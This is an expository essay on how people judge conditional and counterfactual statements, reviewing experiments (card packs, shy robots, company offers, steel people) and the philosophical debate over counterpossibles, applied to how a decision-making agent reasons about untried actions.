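### Ninety red cards in a hundred

Frank Ramsey suggested that people judge "if $X$ then $Y$" by supposing $X$ for a moment and asking how strongly they would then believe $Y$. This leads to a prediction that the philosopher Dorothy Edgington calls "the Equation":

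$$P(\text{if }X\text{ then }Y)=P(Y\mid X).$$

Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of "If"*, tested it with imaginary packs of 2,000 cards. Every card had a red or blue A or B. Participants learned how many cards of each kind the pack held, then judged the statement "If a card has an A, then it is red". The bottom row of the table comes from a version in which participants said only whether the statement was true.

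| | Pack 1 | Pack 2 | Pack 3 | Pack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red A | 900 | 900 | 90 | 100 |
| Blue A | 100 | 900 | 10 | 100 |
| Red B | 500 | 100 | 950 | 900 |
| Blue B | 500 | 100 | 950 | 900 |
| Probability of an A | 50% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Probability of red given an A | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of a red A | 45% | 45% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Probability of anything but a blue A | 95% | 55% | 99.5% | 95% |
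| People who called the statement true | 21% | 10% | 20% | 12% |

The three probabilities below "Probability of an A" correspond to three ways of reading the statement. The last is the reading used in elementary logic, where an "if" statement is false only when its premise is true and its outcome is false.

In the first experiment, 61 high-school students judged all four packs. In the second, an internet survey of 2,255 people, each person judged one. Both times, the proportion of A cards that were red had by far the largest effect on people's estimates. In the survey, 52 percent gave the statement exactly the probability they gave to red given an A, 10 percent gave it the probability of a red A, and hardly anyone followed elementary logic. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, found much the same in three experiments, where half of the participants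 used the conditional probability and most of the others used the probability that both parts were true.

Appel could still be right that people don't calculate the ratio, even though it is the most common answer, because they can reach the same number another way. With pack 3, someone can ignore the 1,900 B cards and notice that 90 of the 100 A cards are red, without working out that an A has a probability of 5 percent. Oberauer and Wilhelm suggest that people generally do something like this. They use the premise to pick out a set of possible situations, picture the outcome within it, and ignore everything outside it. That is close to imagining $X$ and looking at what follows. The experiments confirm that most people's answers agree with the ratio, but don't show that anyone got them by dividing.

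The packs also give some idea of what happens when the premise gets rarer. An A is ten times rarer in pack 3 than in pack 1, but 90 percent of the A cards are red in both, and almost the same share of people called the statement true. Their probability estimates were somewhat higher when the pack held more red As, even when they were asked directly for the probability of red given an A, which hadn't changed. Those packs also held more As overall, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference raised the estimates. A 5 percent premise is also still far more likely than a 0.01 percent one, where a trader can move the conditional price at almost no cost.

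Zhao (2009) points out that people often can't judge a conditional probability by counting cases, because there are too many or too few. A premise this rare leaves no cases to count. People would also struggle to divide one probability by the other. Someone who thinks in whole percentages would round both the 0.04 percent probability of "left" and the 0.02 percent probability of "left and prize" to zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Yet people easily answer questions about far less likely premises, so they must have some other method. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it favours Appel.

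The people who answered with the probability of a red A made a mistake. López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *The probability of conditionals*, explain it by saying that people's first, intuitive picture of a conditional leaves out the case that would make it false. The mistake is modest when the premise is likely, but for pack 3, where an A is rare, it gives 4.5 percent for "if A, then red" and 0.5 percent for "if A, then blue", so both statements seem almost certainly wrong. Anyone who judged an untried action this way would think a good result very unlikely, even if the action would probably produce one.

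### Shy robots

Results since 2003 have been less favorable to the Equation. Lassiter and Li (2024), in *Pragmatic intrusion in probability judgment*, describe an experiment by Douven, Elqayam and Mirabile with conditionals such as "If robots become shy, Ukraine will be allowed to join the EU". If robots have nothing to do with the EU, supposing that they become shy should not change Ukraine's chances of joining. People who were asked to suppose it mostly answered that way, but they gave the conditional itself a lower probability.

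Lassiter and Li repeated the comparison with 100 people, splitting them into groups that answered different versions of the questions. These are the mean answers for conditionals with unconnected parts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | $Y$ on its own | With $X$ | With "not $X$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How probable is "If $X$, $Y$"? | 51.9 | 26.7 | 22.1 |
| Suppose $X$. How likely is $Y$? | 53.2 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

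No set of probabilities that obeys the Equation could produce the first row. Either $X$ is true or it isn't, so

$$P(Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)+P(\text{not }X)\,P(Y\mid\text{not }X).$$

This makes $P(Y)$ a weighted average of the other two numbers, so it must lie between them. But 51.9 is about twice as large as either. The second row comes close to satisfying the formula.

Some psychologists conclude that "if" means more than the Equation allows, and that a conditional is acceptable only when one can infer the outcome from the premise. Lassiter and Li think the low ratings have more to do with how strange the sentences are. To separate the two explanations, they used conditionals with an obvious connection and then removed it. In one example, Alicia's umbrella is broken, and the conditional is "If Alicia's umbrella was in her bag yesterday, she did not get wet." A broken umbrella makes no difference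 to whether she got wet, so one can't infer the outcome from the premise, but the sentence still makes sense. The average ratings matched the Equation for six of these ten conditionals and missed it only slightly for three more, but clearly violated it for all ten of the shy-robot kind.

Their explanation also covers a result they cite from Fugard, Pfeifer and Mayerhofer. Most people gave a probability of 1 to "If the card shows a 2, it shows an even number", but a probability of 0 to "If the card shows a 2, it shows a 2 or a 4". The second statement is a peculiar thing to say, but it can't be false.

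Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, reviewed the evidence for the Equation two years before the umbrella experiment and concluded that newer findings had at least partly undermined many of the studies supporting it. The umbrella results answer one important group of those findings. Whether or not the Equation holds, the robot experiments are relevant to how easily people can be swayed, because replacing "if" with "suppose" nearly doubled the average answer, from 26.7 to 50.4, without giving participants any new facts.

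Lassiter and Li attribute this to the lack of a connection rather than to the unlikely premise that robots become shy, but their experiment wasn't set up to vary how likely the premises were. *Temporal Shift Length and Antecedent Occurrence Likelihood Modulate Counterfactual Conditional Comprehension* did vary likelihood, and recorded people's brain responses to Chinese counterfactuals of the form "if it had not been for". Less likely premises produced a larger N400, a signal that tends to grow when a word is hard to fit into its context. This may mean that readers keep the real situation in mind alongside the imagined one, though it could also come from the wording of the less likely premises. The study examined how people understand such sentences and didn't test how reliable their conclusions from them are.

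### Walking off a cliff

Even when people do use conditional probability, they may not use it the way an agent should. Appel points out that if he imagines walking off a cliff, he concludes that he would be badly hurt. If he instead learned that he had walked off one, he would also conclude that something had probably gone wrong in his brain. When he imagines the event, he changes one thing and uses the laws of physics to predict what follows, whereas when he learns of it, he also treats it as evidence about its causes.

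When an agent conditions on an unlikely action, its conditional price mostly reflects what happens when it explores, whereas a person can imagine the action without considering why they would take it.

Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested the Equation on statements about causes, including counterfactual ones. They used people's estimates of how likely each combination of a cause and an effect was to calculate the probability of the cause, of the effect given the cause, and of the effect without the cause. They then checked how well each predicted the probability people gave to the conditional. The results supported the Equation for counterfactuals as well.

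This doesn't show whether people imagine a change or treat the premise as evidence, because for many statements about causes both lead to the same expectation. If watering a plant is connected with its survival only through the water's effect, then learning that someone watered it and imagining that someone did lead us to expect the same outcome. The expectations differ when the premise is itself a symptom of something. If a gardener waters only the plants that are already dying, learning that he watered one is a reason to expect it to die, but imagining that he watered a healthy one isn't. Appel's cliff and Newcomb's problem are both cases where the premise is a symptom.

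### Two companies

Many people reason badly about hypotheticals even when there are only two cases and the rule is simple, which suggests that they don't imagine each case and work out its consequences. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked people to make an offer for a company that was equally likely to have either of two values, without telling them which. If the offer was at least as high as the value, the buyer got the company and resold it for 1.5 times its value. Otherwise there was no sale.

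Suppose the two possible values are 20 and 120. An offer of 120 always secures the company, but half the time the buyer has paid 120 for something they can resell for only 30. Another group faced essentially the same calculation without any uncertainty. There were two companies, one worth 20 and one worth 120, and the buyer made a single offer that went to both. The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that the average result would be the same in both.

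| Values | Offer the lower value | Offer the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 120 | 30 − 20 = 10 | (30 − 120) + (180 − 120) = −30 |
| 48 and 54 | 72 − 48 = 24 | (72 − 54) + (81 − 54) = 45 |

A good buyer offers the lower value when the two values are far apart and the higher one when they are close together. Participants played 20 rounds with values far apart, then 5 with values close together. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted participants as successful if they made the best offer in each of the last ten rounds. Of the 183 people given two real companies, 41.5 percent succeeded, compared with 19.7 percent of the 188 people given one company of uncertain value.

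Enjoyment of gambling doesn't explain the gap, though it might be why some people offered 120. When the values are close together, the higher offer is best however much someone likes risk, and on those rounds alone 65 percent of people succeeded with two companies and 47.9 percent with one. The experimenters also had participants choose directly between lotteries with the same payoffs, and accounting for those choices left the difference between the groups basically unchanged.

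A third group dealt with a single company whose value they knew, and 62.6 percent consistently offered exactly that value, which is the best possible offer. Making the single company's value uncertain reduced the success rate by 42.9 percentage points. About half of this drop already appeared with two companies of known value, where people had twice as many cases to think about. The rest came from not knowing which case was real.

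The participants' advice to later players suggests that people did worse under uncertainty partly because they considered fewer of the possible outcomes. There are four outcomes, one for each combination of a value and a sensible offer. With two real companies, 52.5 percent of people mentioned all four in their advice, compared with 26.6 percent with one uncertain company. People may have considered outcomes they didn't mention, but accounting for the difference in advice removed more than half of the gap in success. Practice with one case at a time helped a little. People who had first made 25 offers for companies of known value had a success rate of 27.8 percent in the uncertain version.

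Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Esponda and Vespa, in which only one of the possible cases affected which choice was best. When participants knew they were in that case, about three quarters of them eventually chose correctly. When they then had to choose without knowing which case they were in, only about a fifth did, so most of those who failed already knew the right choice for the case that mattered but didn't use it.

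These results limit what Appel's second claim can explain. The rule in the company game is about as compact as a rule can be, and the participants had it in front of them. Anyone who applied it to each case in turn could have found the right answer, but many people never did. Both cases had a 50 percent chance, so the failure doesn't depend on a premise being unlikely. People are probably even less inclined to work through a case they expect never to happen.

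### People made of steel

Appel's account works better for impossible premises. In *How people think about the truth of hypothetical impossibilities*, Byrne (2023) reports four experiments on sentences such as "If people were made of steel, they would not bruise easily". She proposes that people treat these like any other counterfactual. They use what they know about the real world to try to build a consistent picture of the premise and the outcome together, and accept the sentence if they succeed.

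Participants accepted that people made of steel would not bruise, and rejected the opposite claim. Everyone knows that steel is hard and that hard things don't bruise, so steel people are easy to picture without bruises and difficult to picture with them. When participants lacked the relevant knowledge, they were often willing to accept both a claim and its opposite, as with whether Plato would have a small nose if he were identical to Socrates. They rejected both "If houses were made of spaghetti, their engines would be noisy" and the same sentence with "would not be noisy".

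People are quite sure what follows from the premise about steel, even though it has no chance of coming true, because they rely on a general fact about hard materials that the premise doesn't change. They are unsure about Plato's nose because they don't know how big Socrates' nose was. The probability of the premise doesn't seem to affect either judgement, as one would expect if people imagine the premise instead of dividing by its probability.

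Byrne also argues that her results rule out the idea that people compare each sentence with its opposite and pick the more probable one. The sentences about spaghetti houses are the best evidence for this, because the probabilities of noisy and quiet engines given the premise would have to add up to 1, and people rejected both. But houses don't have engines, so these sentences are as odd as the ones about shy robots, and people may have rejected them for the same reason. The sentences about Plato are weaker evidence, because someone who gave each nose a 50 percent chance could reasonably say that either sentence could be true.

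People's judgments about a counterfactual can also change with how they imagine it. In one of Byrne's examples, sheep and wolves are alike. If the wolves are imagined as resembling sheep, they all eat grass, but if the sheep are imagined as resembling wolves, none of them do. The philosopher David Lewis discussed a similar pair of claims about the Korean War. If Caesar had been in command, he might have used the atom bomb, or he might have used catapults. The first seems right to someone thinking about the weapons available in Korea, and the second to someone thinking about the army Caesar had. A speaker can prompt the second answer just by mentioning catapults beforehand, whereas a manipulator has to spend at least a little money to move a conditional price.

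The comparison with the market is limited because the influence has different sources. A manipulator gains influence over a conditional price as the condition becomes less likely, whereas a clever speaker can influence the answer about Caesar because the question doesn't specify what to keep the same. That speaker would find it no easier to persuade someone that steel people would bruise than that steel cars would, even though steel people are far less likely. None of these experiments measured how much effort it takes to change someone's mind about a premise as its probability falls towards zero, so whether human judgements become easier to sway in that way is unknown. The available evidence suggests that missing knowledge and ambiguous questions matter more than improbability.

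People also rarely choose such premises for themselves, which may be relevant. Byrne notes that someone thinking about a plane crash is much more likely to say "if there hadn't been a bird strike" than "if there hadn't been gravity".

### If 5 + 7 were 13

People can't be made of steel, but supposing that someone is doesn't contradict arithmetic. If an agent's program provably makes it go right, and the agent asks what would happen if it went left, it has to reason from a premise that contradicts arithmetic. Philosophers disagree about whether one way of reasoning from such a premise can be better than another.

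In the standard theory of counterfactuals, "if $X$ were true, $Y$ would be true" holds when $Y$ is true in all the closest possible worlds where $X$ is true. If $X$ is impossible, there are no worlds where $X$ is true, so the counterfactual is trivially true whatever $Y$ is. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts that all such counterfactuals, called counterpossibles, are trivially true, and he thinks people who disagree are mistaken.

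Counterfactuals like these would be as useless to an agent as the conditional prices of a logical inductor when the condition costs nothing.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the everyday view that some counterpossibles are false. One example concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compasses. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, the sick children in the mountains of South America surely would not have cared, since they would never have heard about it. But if every counterpossible is true, it is also true that they would have cared if he had succeeded.

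Their theory keeps the standard one and adds impossible worlds. Write $w\,R_X\,w'$ if the world $w'$ is like $w$ in the relevant ways except that $X$ is true there. Then, at any possible world $w$,

$$\text{"if }X\text{, then }Y\text{" is true at }w\iff Y\text{ is true at every }w'\text{ with }w\,R_X\,w'.$$

The ordinary laws of logic determine which complex sentences are true in a possible world, but in an impossible world each sentence gets its truth value separately, so 5 + 7 can be 13 there without 0 being 1. If a counterfactual's premise could be true, we consider only possible worlds, so reasoning about ordinary counterfactuals doesn't change.

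Williamson objects that such examples stop being persuasive when one thinks them through. Suppose someone asks you what 5 + 7 is and you answer 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, you would have got the sum wrong, and false that you would have got it right. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on, until after twelve steps 0 would be 1. You gave 0 right answers, so if 0 were 1, you would have given 1 right answer. Williamson concludes that the case for "right" is as strong as the case for "wrong", only less obvious.

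Berto and colleagues reply that the two arguments rely on different assumptions. To conclude that you got the sum wrong, you only have to hold fixed that you answered 11 and that 11 isn't 13. Williamson's argument also needs the rule that taking 1 from a number being added takes 1 from the total. Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 is already supposing that addition works differently, so they have little reason to expect that rule to hold.

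There are occasions when one should keep it. Mathematicians often prove that something is impossible by supposing it and deriving a contradiction. For instance, suppose that 7 were the largest prime number. Multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 7 and add 1, which gives 5,041. Dividing 5,041 by any number from 2 to 7 leaves a remainder of 1. It would therefore have no prime factor smaller than itself and would have to be prime. But it is larger than 7, so it couldn't be prime. Since no number is both, 7 isn't the largest prime. (In fact, 5,041 is 71 times 71.)

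Williamson argues that anyone who thinks some counterpossibles are false cannot justify reasoning like this, since numbers with a largest prime might not obey the usual rules of division. Berto and colleagues answer that what stays fixed depends on the purpose of the conversation. In a proof, everyone keeps the rules of arithmetic because the point is to see what they imply. But it makes no sense to keep the rule that every number has a successor when discussing finitism, the view that there are only finitely many numbers. In that discussion, one can say that if there were a largest number, there would be a largest prime.

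Williamson also thinks people reject some counterpossibles because they use a rule of thumb, rejecting "if $X$, then not $Y$" whenever they accept "if $X$, then $Y$". He thinks the rule works for ordinary premises but misleads people about impossible ones. But as Berto and colleagues point out, "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and it still seems true if the ending is changed to "it would not be raining". With the endings "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both sentences seem false. The rule predicts neither result. Byrne's experiments found both patterns among people who weren't arguing for a theory.

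This weakens Williamson's explanation of the mistake, but people could still be making one. He compares their judgements with the sentence "Every unicorn is hornless", which sounds false although modern logic counts it as true, because there are no unicorns. Berto and colleagues reply that the comparison assumes what he needs to prove, which is that there are no impossible situations for a counterfactual to describe, just as there are no unicorns. That seems right, so neither experiments nor examples will settle the matter alone. The more pressing problem for someone designing an agent is that the theory allows false counterpossibles without determining which ones are false, because impossible worlds don't have to obey any laws. Which ones are false depends entirely on $R_X$, and so on somebody's judgement about what to keep fixed.

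### When the premise breaks the rules

Compact rules help people reason about untried actions in physics because the actions don't change the rules. When an engineer imagines a bridge that nobody has built, gravity acts on it as it does on any other. A premise like "5 + 7 is 13" contradicts the rules themselves, and their compactness then makes the premise harder to reason about. A few axioms determine every sum, so a change to one sum spreads to all the others within a few steps. In the machine whose million settings have nothing in common, you could change one row of the table without changing any other.

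A reasoner with such a premise has to give up some rules and keep others. This is easy in the example of steel people, where one gives up the fact that people consist of flesh and bone and keeps the fact that hard things don't bruise. The fork in the road can be just as easy. "The agent goes left" contradicts a calculation about the agent's own program, and that calculation has nothing to do with where the prizes are. If the agent gives up only the calculation, its general knowledge about roads and prizes is as useful to it as physics is to the engineer. Benson-Tilsen's separate markets build in this choice by making the action an input, and Appel's own market approximates it by keeping whatever is much easier to prove than the falsity of the premise.

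In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that provably takes both boxes has two sensible but conflicting ways to work out what taking only the big box would yield. It could hold the box's contents fixed, like the traders with the physical hypothesis, and conclude that it would get nothing. Or it could hold fixed the rule that the prediction matches the choice, like the traders with the logical hypothesis, and conclude that it would get 10 dollars. Both answers follow from simple rules that have never failed, and learning more such rules about boxes or predictors wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

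Appel thinks mathematics lies somewhere between physics and a row of unrelated levers, though he isn't sure. In conversation, people can let context settle whether Caesar gets catapults or atom bombs, because little depends on the answer. But whether the agent earns 1 dollar or 10 depends on what it keeps fixed.
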